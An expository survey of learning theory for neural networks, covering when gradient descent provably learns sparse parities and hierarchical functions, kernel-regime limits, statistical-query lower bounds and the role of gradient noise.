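# When gradient descent provably learns sparse and hierarchical functions: sample and width bounds for neural networks

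## What a proof of learnability states

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training a network means choosing weights so that the function reproduces a set of examples. The standard method is gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them by small amounts in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find a good network in general, but researchers have proved that it does for certain families of functions, and have worked out how many examples, neurons and steps are enough. These functions have hidden structure that can be used in training. Sparse functions depend on only a few of their many inputs, and hierarchical functions are built up in stages from simpler parts.

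### Networks, losses and gradient descent

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation. A popular activation is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Neurons that read the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The depth of a network is its number of layers; its width, N, is the number of neurons in a layer. Most of the theorems concern two-layer networks, which have one hidden layer of neurons and an output layer that adds up their results:

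f(x) = a₁σ(⟨w₁, x⟩ + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(⟨w_N, x⟩ + b_N)

Here x is a list of d inputs and ⟨w, x⟩ is their sum weighted by w.

The network f has to match an unknown target function that produces the labels. Its squared loss on an input x with label y is (f(x) − y)². The training loss is the average of this loss over the n training samples. The population loss is the average over the whole distribution the samples came from, so it measures how well the network does on new inputs, but it can't be computed exactly. A proof of learnability has to bound the population loss, because a large network can memorise its training labels and still fail to predict the labels of new inputs.

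Gradient descent updates all the weights θ by the rule θ ← θ − η∇loss(θ), where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of samples at each step. Online SGD draws a new batch each time and uses it only once, so each estimate equals the gradient of the population loss on average, and memorising is not a concern. The number of samples grows with the number of steps, so a procedure that needs a million steps needs at least a million samples.

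### Representing, identifying, finding

Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, separate three easily confused questions: what a network can express, how many examples learning takes, and how much computation it takes. A parity function shows how much the answers can differ. Its label is the product of k of the d inputs, each of which is +1 or −1, and the learner does not know which k inputs matter.

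Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a two-layer network of width k can represent a parity, however large d is. Expressiveness is seldom the obstacle to learning other targets either. Livni and colleagues recall that any function of d bits that a computer can evaluate in T operations fits into a network with depth proportional to T and about T² neurons.

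Identifying the parity also takes few examples if computation is unlimited. With d = 100 and k = 4, there are 3,921,225 possible sets of inputs. The parity of each wrong set matches the label of a random example with probability one half, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 32 examples, the expected number of wrong sets remaining is below 0.001. In general, about k log d examples suffice.

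Finding the set by gradient descent is harder. Suppose the learner guesses a set and measures how well the product of those inputs correlates with the label. On uniformly random inputs, the correlation is exactly zero unless the whole set is right, so a guess with three correct inputs out of four scores the same as a guess with none. Barak and colleagues cite a lower bound of order dᵏ for methods that learn through statistical queries, which are requests for averages answered up to some error. For d = 100 and k = 4, that is on the order of a hundred million queries, even though 32 examples are enough to determine the set.

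The difficulty depends on the method. When the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination finds the set in polynomial time, because rewriting +1 and −1 as 0 and 1 turns a parity into a linear equation. A small rate of random label errors breaks this method, and researchers commonly believe that every algorithm then needs a number of steps whose exponent in d grows with k. Since dᵏ is polynomial in d when k is fixed, "polynomial time" distinguishes little here, and the theorems are better compared by their exponents.

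In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say that the field has studied, in roughly this order, what models can represent, when learning from finite samples generalises, and the dynamics of training.

### Why the theorems fix an input distribution

If modern cryptography is sound, no guarantee of this kind can cover every small network and every distribution of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) bases the argument on a public-key encryption scheme whose decryption rule is a conjunction of linear yes-or-no tests, which a two-layer network can compute. Anyone can encrypt random messages with the public key and so produce as many labelled examples of decryption as they like. An efficient learner trained on those examples could then decrypt new ciphertexts, so no such learner exists if the scheme is secure. The inputs in this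 construction are ciphertexts, which look nothing like photographs or sentences, so a natural next step is to assume better-behaved inputs.

That is necessary but not sufficient. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) examines assumptions on the inputs and on the target separately. Under a cryptographic assumption, for almost any target in a simple class of small ReLU networks, there is an input distribution on which the target cannot be learned by any polynomial-time method whose behaviour is unaffected by linear changes of the inputs. Gradient descent with a standard rescaling of the data is such a method. Even when the inputs are well behaved, such as Gaussian, gradient-based methods generally cannot learn targets of the form ψ(⟨w, x⟩) with ψ periodic, because the gradient carries almost no information about w. Learnability theorems therefore restrict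 both the inputs and the target.

Most proofs assume one of two input distributions. In the Boolean setting, each of the d inputs is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the Gaussian setting, each is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. In both settings all the inputs have the same distribution, so the network can learn which ones matter only from the labels. The Gaussian distribution is also unchanged by rotation, which can reduce a d-dimensional problem to a single number. For example, Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, show that when the target depends on a single direction and the learner knows the function but not the direction, the population loss of a guess depends only on the overlap between the guessed direction and the true one.

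This symmetry can also make problems harder than they would be on slightly biased data. For the parity x₁x₂x₃, changing each input's mean from 0 to ½ raises the covariance between x₁ and the label from 0 to 3/16. An irrelevant input still has covariance 0, so simple averages can identify each relevant input separately. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, prove more generally that after a random shift of the input means, SGD on a two-layer ReLU network can learn any sparse Boolean function from about d² samples. A lower bound for uniform inputs therefore depends on both the target and the input distribution.

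### Expanding a function into products of inputs

Which averages carry a signal? For Boolean inputs a classical expansion answers this exactly. Consider the majority of three bits, which is +1 when at least two of them are +1. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, writes it as a polynomial:

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃

To derive it, add eight polynomials, one for each possible input, each of which equals the majority at its own input and 0 at the other seven. The polynomial for (−1, +1, −1), where the majority is −1, is

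−1 · (1 − x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 · (1 − x₃)/2

Multiplying out all eight and adding them leaves only the four terms above. As a check, if two bits are +1 and one is −1, the bits sum to 1 and their product is −1, which gives ½ + ½ = 1.

The same construction writes any function of d bits as a weighted sum of products of distinct bits. This sum is unique and is called the function's Fourier expansion. The products are parities, and the product of two different parities averages to zero over all inputs, so the coefficient of each parity is the average of the label times that parity. Majority agrees with x₁ on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so the coefficient of x₁ is 6/8 − 2/8 = ½. It agrees with x₁x₂x₃ on two and disagrees on six, so that coefficient is −½. The coefficient of x₁x₂ is zero because flipping all three bits reverses the majority but leaves x₁x₂ unchanged.

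Majority and the parity x₁x₂x₃ both depend on three inputs. Majority's expansion has three single-input terms, so each relevant input correlates with the label by itself. The parity's expansion is a single term of degree three, so knowing only one or two of the inputs gives no information about the label. The leap quantifies this difference as the largest number of new inputs that a learner must discover at once.

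For Gaussian inputs, the Hermite polynomials serve the same purpose. The first few are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The product of any two different ones averages to zero, and every function of z with finite average square is a weighted sum of them and a constant. With several inputs, the expansion uses products of Hermite polynomials of the separate inputs, much as the Boolean expansion uses products of the inputs themselves.

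### Sparse functions and hierarchical functions

A sparse Boolean function depends on only k of its d inputs, with k much smaller than d. With Gaussian inputs, a natural generalization is to let the function depend on any k directions, so that f(x) = g(Mx), where M turns the d inputs into k weighted sums. Statisticians call this a multi-index model, or a single-index model when k = 1. According to Bruna and Hsu, a search over candidate subspaces can identify the directions to accuracy ε from about dk/ε² samples. That search is generally intractable, so here too, having enough samples to identify the directions does not mean they can be found efficiently.

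A hierarchical function can be computed in L levels, where each level is a simple function of the one before. "Simple" has several definitions. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses a graph in which every vertex takes input from at most a fixed number of others. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) uses a hierarchy of labels, where each label is the sign of a low-degree polynomial in the labels of the level below. In its computer vision example, labels such as "curved line" or "dark region" are inputs to labels such as "leaf" or "rectangle".

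A function can be hierarchical without being sparse. One example groups 243 bits in threes, replaces each group with its majority to leave 81 bits, and repeats until one bit is left. This takes five levels and 121 three-bit majorities, and every one of the 243 inputs can affect the answer. Some authors call such functions "compositionally sparse" because each part reads few inputs even though the whole reads all of them. A sparse function can also lack a hierarchy. For example, a target might use only 20 of a million inputs and assign a random label to each of their 2²⁰ patterns. Almost certainly, no circuit of 20,000 two-input operations computes it, because there are far fewer such circuits than ways to assign the labels. In practice, the 20 inputs have no useful intermediate results.

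Hierarchy is known to help with the first two questions. *Position* (2025), an argument for putting compositional sparsity at the centre of deep learning theory, restates a 2017 theorem of Poggio and colleagues that compares the parameters needed to approximate a compositionally sparse function to accuracy ε. A deep network whose structure matches the function's compositional graph needs on the order of d/ε² parameters, while a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) gives sample bounds that are exponential in the number of inputs to each part, not in d.

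Gradient descent can't always make use of the stages in which a function can be computed. The parity x₁x₂x₃x₄ can also be computed in stages, first x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, then their product. But neither intermediate product correlates with the label, so gradient descent gains nothing from these stages. For it to benefit, the lower levels must either correlate with the final label or be supplied as extra labels, as Daniely assumes.

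### The parts of a theorem

A complete statement has to name the class of targets, the input distribution, the network, how its weights start, how it trains, and what all this costs and achieves. One result of Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, does so for a single term of degree k ≥ 2:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Target class | The product of k unknown inputs, or the degree-k Hermite polynomial of one |
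| Input distribution | Independent standard Gaussians |
| Architecture | Two layers, smooth activation |
| Initialisation | First-layer weights ±1/√d at random; tiny second-layer weights; small random biases |
| Training procedure | Online SGD on the first layer, with a projection that keeps weights bounded; then online SGD on the second layer, with a penalty on large weights |
| Width | A power of 1/ε, independent of d |
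| Steps | About dᵏ⁻¹ for the first layer, up to logarithmic factors; a power of 1/ε for the second |
| Samples | One per step |
| Final error | Population loss at most ε, with probability close to 1 − ε when d is large |

Leaving out a row can make a result look much stronger than it is. Barak and colleagues prove that SGD on a two-layer network of width about 2ᵏ learns a parity in a number of steps that does not depend on d, but the batch size is d raised to a power proportional to k. The probability of success matters too. For a single-index target of known shape, Cornacchia and colleagues need only about d(ln d)² samples, but their guarantee holds with probability just under one half, because half of all random starting directions point away from the true one.

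### Training one layer at a time

The procedure in the table is layerwise training, in which one layer trains while the others stay fixed. Practitioners usually train all layers together, but joint training is hard to analyze, so proofs treat the layers separately. In a two-layer network, this makes the training of each layer tractable, though for different reasons.

Once the first layer stops moving, the network is linear in the remaining weights a₁, …, a_N. The squared loss is then convex, a bowl with no false bottoms, and standard results show that gradient descent approaches the lowest point. (If the first layer never moves noticeably from its random start, this is the whole of training, and the network is in the kernel regime.)

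For the first layer the trick is to begin with very small output weights. Up to a constant factor, the gradient for neuron j on one sample is

(f(x) − y) · aⱼ · σ′(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ) · x

The other neurons affect the gradient for wⱼ only through f(x). While the output weights are tiny, f(x) is close to zero and the gradient reduces to −y · aⱼ · σ′(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ) · x. Each neuron then moves almost independently of the others, driven by the correlation between the label and a function of the input. The size of that correlation can be computed from the Fourier or Hermite expansion of the target.

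Layerwise training freezes the output layer during the first phase, so the network does not fit the target and the error does not shrink. The first-layer weights therefore keep growing even after the network has identified the right inputs, and Abbe and colleagues add the projection for this reason. In their experiments, ordinary SGD on both layers at once learns without the projection. A theorem about layerwise training also may not hold for joint training. Barak and colleagues give an example in which greedy layer-by-layer training cannot succeed but training all the layers together does.

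## Training with fixed random features

The second phase of layerwise training is easy to analyse because the hidden layer is fixed. The first general guarantees for neural networks rely on a similar simplification. If a network is wide enough and its output is suitably scaled, gradient descent can train all the layers at once while barely changing any hidden weight. The network then behaves like a linear model on random features, so we can use classical statistics to determine what it can learn and how many samples it needs.

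### From a network to a linear model

Let θ₀ be the initial weights. If the trained weights θ are close to θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇f(x; θ₀)⟩

where ∇f lists the derivatives of the output with respect to all the weights. The right-hand side is still nonlinear in the input x, but it is linear in θ, so fitting it by least squares is a convex problem.

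*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) splits these derivatives into two groups for a two-layer network without biases. The derivative with respect to the output weight aⱼ is σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩), which gives N features. The derivative with respect to the hidden weights wⱼ is aⱼσ′(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)x, which gives another Nd features. The initial weights alone determine these features, so they are random functions fixed before training. A model that uses only the first group is called a random features model, and is equivalent to training the output layer on top of an untrained hidden layer.

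A single gradient step on the training loss shows how the linear model generalises. To first order, the step changes the prediction at x by

−(2η/n) · [K(x, x₁)(f(x₁) − y₁) + … + K(x, xₙ)(f(xₙ) − yₙ)]

where K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩. Each training error therefore corrects the prediction at x in proportion to K, which acts as a measure of similarity between inputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave K its name. They proved that as the hidden layers of a network of any fixed depth become infinitely wide, K converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the initial weights. It also stays constant during training.

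When K is constant, the training error splits into components that each shrink exponentially, at a rate set by the corresponding eigenvalue of the kernel. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the training error goes to zero. Jacot and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues are positive for distinct inputs on a sphere and any non-polynomial activation that meets their smoothness conditions. Gradient descent on the linearised model finds the weights closest to θ₀ among all those that fit the data (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023, *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*). This procedure is kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel.

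### Output scaling decides whether features move

Whether a network is in the kernel regime depends on the scale of its output as well as its width. Consider a two-layer network whose output is α times the sum of its N neurons, with initial weights of constant size. If every neuron moves a distance δ in a direction that improves the fit, the output changes by about Nαδ. Fitting the labels requires a change of constant size, so δ must be about 1/(Nα).

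With α = 1/√N, each neuron moves only about 1/√N, which shrinks to zero as the network grows. With α = 1/N, known as the mean-field scaling, each neuron has to move a constant distance regardless of N. At infinite width, a differential equation for the distribution of neurons then describes training. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) gives conditions under which networks of polynomial width follow this equation.

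*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) makes the estimate precise. Linearisation is accurate when the loss falls substantially before the network's derivatives change much. For N random, centred neurons with output scale α, the paper bounds the ratio of the relative change in the derivatives to the relative change in the loss by about 1/√N + 1/(Nα). For large N, this is small when α = 1/√N but not when α = 1/N. The paper also shows that almost any smooth model, regardless of its number of parameters, can be trained in this "lazy" way if its initial output is near zero and its output is multiplied by a large factor.

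Their experiments suggest that lazy training works poorly. They fitted a two-layer ReLU network to a target made of three neurons in 100 dimensions, and increased the variance of the initial weights to push training into the lazy regime. The training loss still fell to nearly zero, but the test error grew until it matched that of the linearised model. Convolutional networks for image recognition also did worse when trained lazily.

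### The price of a degree-k polynomial

Ghorbani and colleagues proved a lower bound for learning with fixed features when inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius √d, which in high dimension is close to the standard Gaussian. The bound covers every kernel that is unchanged when the same rotation is applied to both inputs. The neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network has this property at any depth if the initial weights are independent Gaussians, so the bound still applies when layers are added.

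With fewer than about d^(ℓ+1) samples, a method that uses fixed random features has at least the error of the best polynomial of degree ℓ. Kernel ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, attains this error once it has more than about d^ℓ samples. Learning a general polynomial of degree k therefore takes about d^k samples. As the number of samples grows, the error falls in steps, one for each degree.

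This lower bound holds for each target function separately, whereas many lower bounds concern only the worst function in a class. For example, the polynomial x₁³ − 3x₁ depends on a single input, but every rotation-invariant kernel method needs about d³ samples to do better than a constant prediction. When d = 1000, this is on the order of a billion samples.

A counting argument shows why sparsity does not help. For fixed training inputs, the kernel method's correction to its initial output is a weighted sum of the n functions K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₙ), whatever the labels are, so it lies in a space of at most n dimensions. On standard Gaussian or uniform ±1 inputs, the M products of k distinct input coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The fractions of their variances that an n-dimensional space can capture add up to at most n, so the method can capture at most a fraction n/M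 of a product's variance on average.

Renumbering the inputs changes neither the kernel nor the distribution, so every product of k inputs is learned equally well on average over training sets. With d = 1000 and k = 4, the number of such products, M, is about 4.1 × 10¹⁰. Whichever four inputs matter, a billion samples capture at most 2.4% of the variance, and capturing half takes at least 20 billion.

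The same reasoning gives a limit on width. Even with infinitely many samples, a random features model with fewer than about d^(ℓ+1) neurons can fit at most the degree-ℓ part of the target. Adding the derivatives with respect to the hidden weights (the tangent features) raises this limit by one degree, because each neuron then contributes d parameters instead of one. In simulations with d between 20 and 100, Ghorbani and colleagues found that random features did no better than a constant prediction on a simple quadratic target. A model with tangent features learned the quadratic but failed on a cubic.

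Linearised networks can do much worse than ordinary ones. If the target is a single neuron, σ(⟨w, x⟩), and σ is not a polynomial, any linearised network of polynomial width always leaves some error. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an earlier proof that gradient descent on a single neuron learns such a target efficiently. Composition further increases the number of samples that kernel methods need. Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023) note in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* that this number is d^(kq) for a degree-q polynomial of a degree-k polynomial.

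### Early theorems for two and three layers

The kernel regime's main appeal at first was that it gave guarantees for networks with trained hidden layers. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018) proved in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* that a wide two-layer ReLU network can learn any target that is a small two-layer network with smooth activations, such as sines or low-degree polynomials. Plain SGD trains the hidden weights while the output weights stay at their random values. The required width is polynomial in 1/ε and in a measure of the target's complexity, and the number of samples hardly depends on the width. The proof works in a regime where the ReLUs can be treated as keeping their initial on-off pattern.

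The theorem holds for every distribution of inputs of length 1. It is consistent with the dᵏ lower bound because the complexity of the target function can grow with d. A typical coordinate of a random unit vector has size about 1/√d, so a degree-k polynomial of one coordinate needs a coefficient of about d^(k/2) to have constant variance. The complexity grows in proportion to that coefficient, and the bound on the number of steps grows with the square of the complexity, so the bound is at least of order dᵏ.

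For three layers, Allen-Zhu and colleagues had to leave the strict kernel regime. Their targets multiply the outputs of smaller networks, and learning them depends on the interaction between two trained hidden layers, which linearisation removes. They replaced the first-order expansion with a second-order one and modified the training algorithm to add random perturbations to the weights, gradually shrink the network and penalise uneven weights. The theorem does not extend to targets built from ReLUs, because the smooth functions they used to approximate a ReLU to accuracy ε have complexity exponential in 1/ε. As one practical motive for going beyond linearisation, they cite a comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, in which a residual network reached 96% accuracy and an infinitely wide network in the kernel regime 77%.

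### Learned and fixed features under every distribution

The lower bounds above depend on the input distribution. A kernel might need far fewer samples if, for instance, the inputs lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. Gradient descent's advantage over kernels also has limits. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that, under certain conditions, gradient descent reaches a small error only if a related tangent kernel does at least somewhat better than random guessing. This left open whether learned features would keep their advantage if the same algorithm had to succeed on every input distribution.

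Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, pose the open problem of whether a class that gradient descent on a natural network can learn under every distribution must have a dimension complexity not much larger than the training time. Dimension complexity is the standard measure of what fixed features can do. For a class of yes-or-no functions, it is the smallest number of features such that every function in the class is exactly the sign of some weighted sum of them. The word "natural" excludes networks built to simulate other algorithms, because such a network could learn parities by Gaussian elimination, even though the dimension complexity of parities is exponential in d.

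In September 2026, Patel settled the corresponding question for statistical query algorithms in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*. The construction divides d = m³ bits into m known blocks of m² bits each. Each block has an unknown conjunction, a list of conditions such as "bit 3 is 1 and bit 8 is 0", and the label is positive if at least one block satisfies its whole list. By an earlier theorem of Razborov and Sherstov, the dimension complexity of this class is exponential in m.

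Learning takes only about exp(m^(2/3)) queries, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. If positive and negative labels are about equally common, some conjunction holds on at least a fraction 1/(3m) of inputs, and the label is positive whenever it holds. That conjunction alone predicts the label slightly better than chance. Patel's algorithm uses a specialised method for learning conjunctions to find a comparable predictor, then combines many of these weak predictors into an accurate one.

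In October 2026, Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class at about the same cost. Each hidden neuron receives the bits of one block together with their negations. Training has two stages:

1. The hidden layer takes a single step of signSGD, which moves every weight by 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, or leaves it alone if its gradient is zero.
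2. The hidden layer then stays fixed while SGD trains the output layer.

Suppose a block has four bits, the conjunction is "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0", and a neuron with a positive output weight is active on just two samples from the batch, 1011 and 1000, both with positive labels. The single step raises the weight of every bit or negated bit that equals 1 in at least one of these samples. It leaves only the weights for "x₁ = 0" and "x₂ = 1" unchanged, and these are the two ways to violate the conjunction. Every input makes exactly four of the eight bits and negations equal to 1, so the raised weights now contribute 4 minus the number of violated conditions, which means the neuron counts violations. In larger blocks it may also count some irrelevant bits, and the output layer compensates by combining many such neurons with different biases.

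The neuron has to be active on the right few samples, but the initial weights are so small that, without noise, nearly every neuron would be active on the whole batch or on none of it. The algorithm therefore adds independent Gaussian noise to each neuron's bias for each sample when it computes the gradient, and discards the noise afterwards. By chance, a few neurons are then active on a useful subset of at most about m^(2/3) samples. These neurons are so rare that the network needs a width of about exp(m^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The total training time has the same form, and the dimension complexity grows faster than any power of the training time.

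The result answers the open problem in the negative, but in a specialised setting. The division into blocks is built into the architecture, and the noise is nearly as large as the range of the initial biases, up to a logarithmic factor. Dimension complexity also requires fixed features to represent every function exactly, so the lower bound does not by itself rule out a smaller set of features that approximates each function well. It remains open whether ordinary SGD without injected noise can achieve a comparable separation.

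## Gradient noise and the limits it sets

Training the hidden layer frees a network from the bounds on fixed features, but only if the gradient moves the hidden weights towards the structure in the target. For some targets, it barely moves them in that direction. This weak signal is an obstacle only when the gradient also contains larger errors. In exact arithmetic, gradient descent could multiply a gradient of size 2⁻¹⁰⁰ by a step size of 2¹⁰⁰ and proceed as usual. Lower bounds for gradient descent therefore assume some error, and their relevance to actual training depends on how realistic that error is.

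### Statistical and correlational queries

In the statistical query (SQ) model, which Kearns introduced in the 1990s, the learner never sees individual samples. It submits a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives a number v that satisfies

|v − E[φ(x, y)]| ≤ τ

where E is the average over the distribution of inputs and labels, and τ is the tolerance. Any number in this range is a valid answer, and the learner has to succeed whichever valid answers it gets. Averaging φ over about 1/τ² samples usually gives a valid answer, so a tolerance translates into a rough sample count.

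A correlational query (CSQ) has the form φ(x, y) = y·h(x), so it measures how strongly the label correlates with a chosen function of the input. When the labels are ±1 and the learner knows the input distribution, general queries are no more powerful, because

φ(x, y) = ½[φ(x, 1) + φ(x, −1)] + ½y[φ(x, 1) − φ(x, −1)]

and the first half does not involve the label. With real-valued labels, general queries can do more. For example, they can use y².

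The population gradient of the squared loss consists of correlational queries. For half the squared loss, which avoids a factor of 2, the derivative with respect to a weight θⱼ is

E[f(x) · ∂f(x)/∂θⱼ] − E[y · ∂f(x)/∂θⱼ]

The first average contains no labels, so the learner can compute it from the input distribution alone. The second is a correlational query with h = ∂f/∂θⱼ, rescaled if necessary. Knowing the derivative to precision τ is therefore equivalent to getting one query answer with tolerance τ, and T steps on a network with P weights use TP answers.

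### How little the gradient depends on the target

Suppose the target is one of M pairwise uncorrelated candidates h₁, …, h_M, each with average square 1. Let g be ∂f/∂θⱼ at fixed network weights.

1. If hᵢ is the true target, the only part of the derivative that depends on the target is the correlation cᵢ = E[hᵢ(x)g(x)].
2. Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular directions, so c₁² + … + c_M² is at most E[g²], by the same reasoning as Pythagoras' theorem. All the candidates share this one budget.
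3. The average of cᵢ² over the candidates is therefore at most E[g²]/M. If E[g²] ≤ 1, at most 1/τ² candidates have a correlation larger than τ in absolute value.
4. For every other candidate, zero is a valid answer. An answer of zero rules out at most 1/τ² candidates, so the learner needs about Mτ² queries to single out the target.

Summing the third step over all the weights bounds the whole gradient. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves that the variance of the gradient across candidate targets is at most G²/M, where G² bounds the average squared length of ∇f. The bound applies to every differentiable architecture, and to the squared loss and common classification losses. Extra depth or width helps only if it makes G² comparable with M.

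This applies to fixed weights. The gradient can be large at weights that already match the target, but training has to reach them first. While the error hides the signal, training can follow the same path for nearly every candidate target.

Different parities are uncorrelated on uniform ±1 inputs, so the argument applies to the k-sparse parities with M equal to the number of possible sets. In the earlier example with d = 100 and k = 4, the root-mean-square correlation is at most 1/√M, or about 0.0005. Estimating one average that precisely takes about four million samples, and in general it takes on the order of dᵏ.

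A neuron's gradient gives the answers to d queries at once, one for each input weight, which reduces the requirement on 1/τ² to about dᵏ⁻¹. The derivative for a single weight gives the same exponent, because it contains the product y·xᵢ, which is a parity of only k − 1 inputs when input i is relevant. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) shows that a sign-based version of SGD attains the query bound.

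More neurons provide more queries, so width can compensate for coarse gradients. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) studies learners whose hidden layer does not change when every query answer is zero. A network's effective width is the number of functions whose weighted sums approximate all its hidden neurons. For sparse parities, the critical effective width is about dᵏ⁻¹τ², up to logarithmic factors, if neurons that differ only in the signs of their weights are treated as the same.

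In this construction, each neuron receives a pool of s inputs. A smaller pool gives a stronger signal, of order s^(−(k−1)/2), and so tolerates a larger error. But it also requires more neurons, about (d/s)ᵏ⁻¹ log d, so that for every relevant input, some pool contains the other k − 1 relevant inputs.

If the parity can involve any subset of the inputs, M rises to 2ᵈ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network on randomly chosen parities of this kind, using 10d hidden ReLUs, which is enough to represent every parity. Learning became harder as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. For d = 30, the bound on the typical correlation is 2⁻¹⁵, or about 0.00003.

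### Four kinds of noise

Real training does not produce worst-case errors of a fixed size, and the word "noise" covers several different things:

| Noise | Where it comes from | Role in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | A finite batch gives a different gradient from the whole population | Averages to zero, but depends on the data and the current weights |
| Injected noise | The algorithm adds random numbers to its gradients or weights | Simplifies lower bounds, and can help training converge |
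| Label noise | Some training labels are wrong | Can make a problem hard for every known efficient algorithm |
| Worst-case query error | The SQ model allows any answer within τ | Includes errors that would never occur in training |

(The noise sensitivity of a function, which measures how often its value changes when random inputs flip, is a property of the target and is important for deep hierarchies.)

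Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, show that noise added to the gradient can prevent learning even when the same amount of noise in the labels would not. They train a network of polynomial size on the population gradient and add Gaussian noise of variance 2^(−d/10) at every step. For large d, the network cannot predict a random parity with accuracy ½ + 2^(−d/10) even after 2^(d/10) steps, whatever its initial weights. If the noise were in the labels instead, rounding would restore them to ±1 and Gaussian elimination would then find the parity.

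Their general bound also shows the effect of batch size. With batches of b fresh samples and injected noise of standard deviation s, the accuracy exceeds ½ by at most

(J/s) · (1/b + C)^(1/4)

Here C is the average squared correlation between two randomly drawn targets. For k-sparse parities, it equals one divided by the number of possible sets. J is the sum of the lengths of the gradient steps the network would take on random labels. The network learns almost nothing when b and 1/C are both very large, but the bound does not limit its accuracy when b = 1.

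### Gradients that reveal whole samples

The bound fails at b = 1 because, as Abbe and Sandon prove, SGD with one sample per step can emulate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. A population gradient averages over all the samples, but the gradient on one sample can store that sample in the weights. The network's initial weights encode a program that processes the stored data, and they depend on the algorithm being emulated but not on the target. The emulation still works if noise of size 1/poly(d) perturbs the weights.

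SGD with larger batches can also emulate any learner that uses samples, if the gradients are precise enough. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) clip each gradient entry to the range [−1, 1] and round it to a multiple of ρ. With batch size b, the emulation is possible on a suitable network if bρ < 1/8. If bρ² is larger than a constant times the logarithm of the product of the number of steps and the number of weights, SGD is no more powerful than learning from statistical queries.

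The first condition comes from counting. The fraction of a batch that satisfies a yes-or-no condition is a multiple of 1/b, so an answer with an error below 1/(2b) reveals the exact count. The learner can use such counts to extract one complete sample:

1. Choose a string of leading bits, initially empty, and count how many samples in a fresh batch begin with it. For each remaining bit, also count how many of those have a 1.
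2. If exactly one sample matches, the counts give all its remaining bits.
3. If several match, extend the string by one bit, chosen at random in proportion to the counts, and repeat with a new batch. If none match, try another batch with the same string.

This takes about d rounds per sample on average. The second condition holds when the sampling error, about 1/√b, is smaller than the rounding error, so that the population average is a valid answer. For batches of 1,000, emulation requires a precision finer than 1/8,000, or about 13 binary digits, while SGD is restricted to statistical queries when the precision is coarser than about 0.03 times a logarithmic factor. The power of SGD between these two values is unknown.

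Gradient descent with precision finer than 1/(8n) can also emulate any learner that uses n samples by reusing the same n samples at every step instead of drawing fresh batches.

These results rule out a general theorem that SGD on every network is limited to what statistical queries can learn. They have much less bearing on networks used in practice, because the constructions need a very particular initialisation, which Abbe, Kamath and colleagues stress is very different from current practice. A lower bound for realistic training has to exclude such networks by assumption.

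### Lower bounds without worst-case errors

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, replace the worst-case error with random Gaussian noise. They also address another weakness of the query argument, which shows that each algorithm fails on some parity but does not explain why a specific one, such as the product of all d inputs, is hard in practice.

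The networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs with Gaussian initial weights, and the loss is the correlation loss, the average of −y·f(x). A network equal to the parity would have a loss of −1. For any fixed parity of k inputs, gradient descent with injected noise on the population loss leaves the loss within exp(−k/18) of zero, unless the width, the number of steps or another parameter is exponentially large in k. For a neuron with random weights and no bias, the average squared correlation between its on-off state and the parity is below 6exp(−k/4), so the weights move almost as they would under the injected noise alone.

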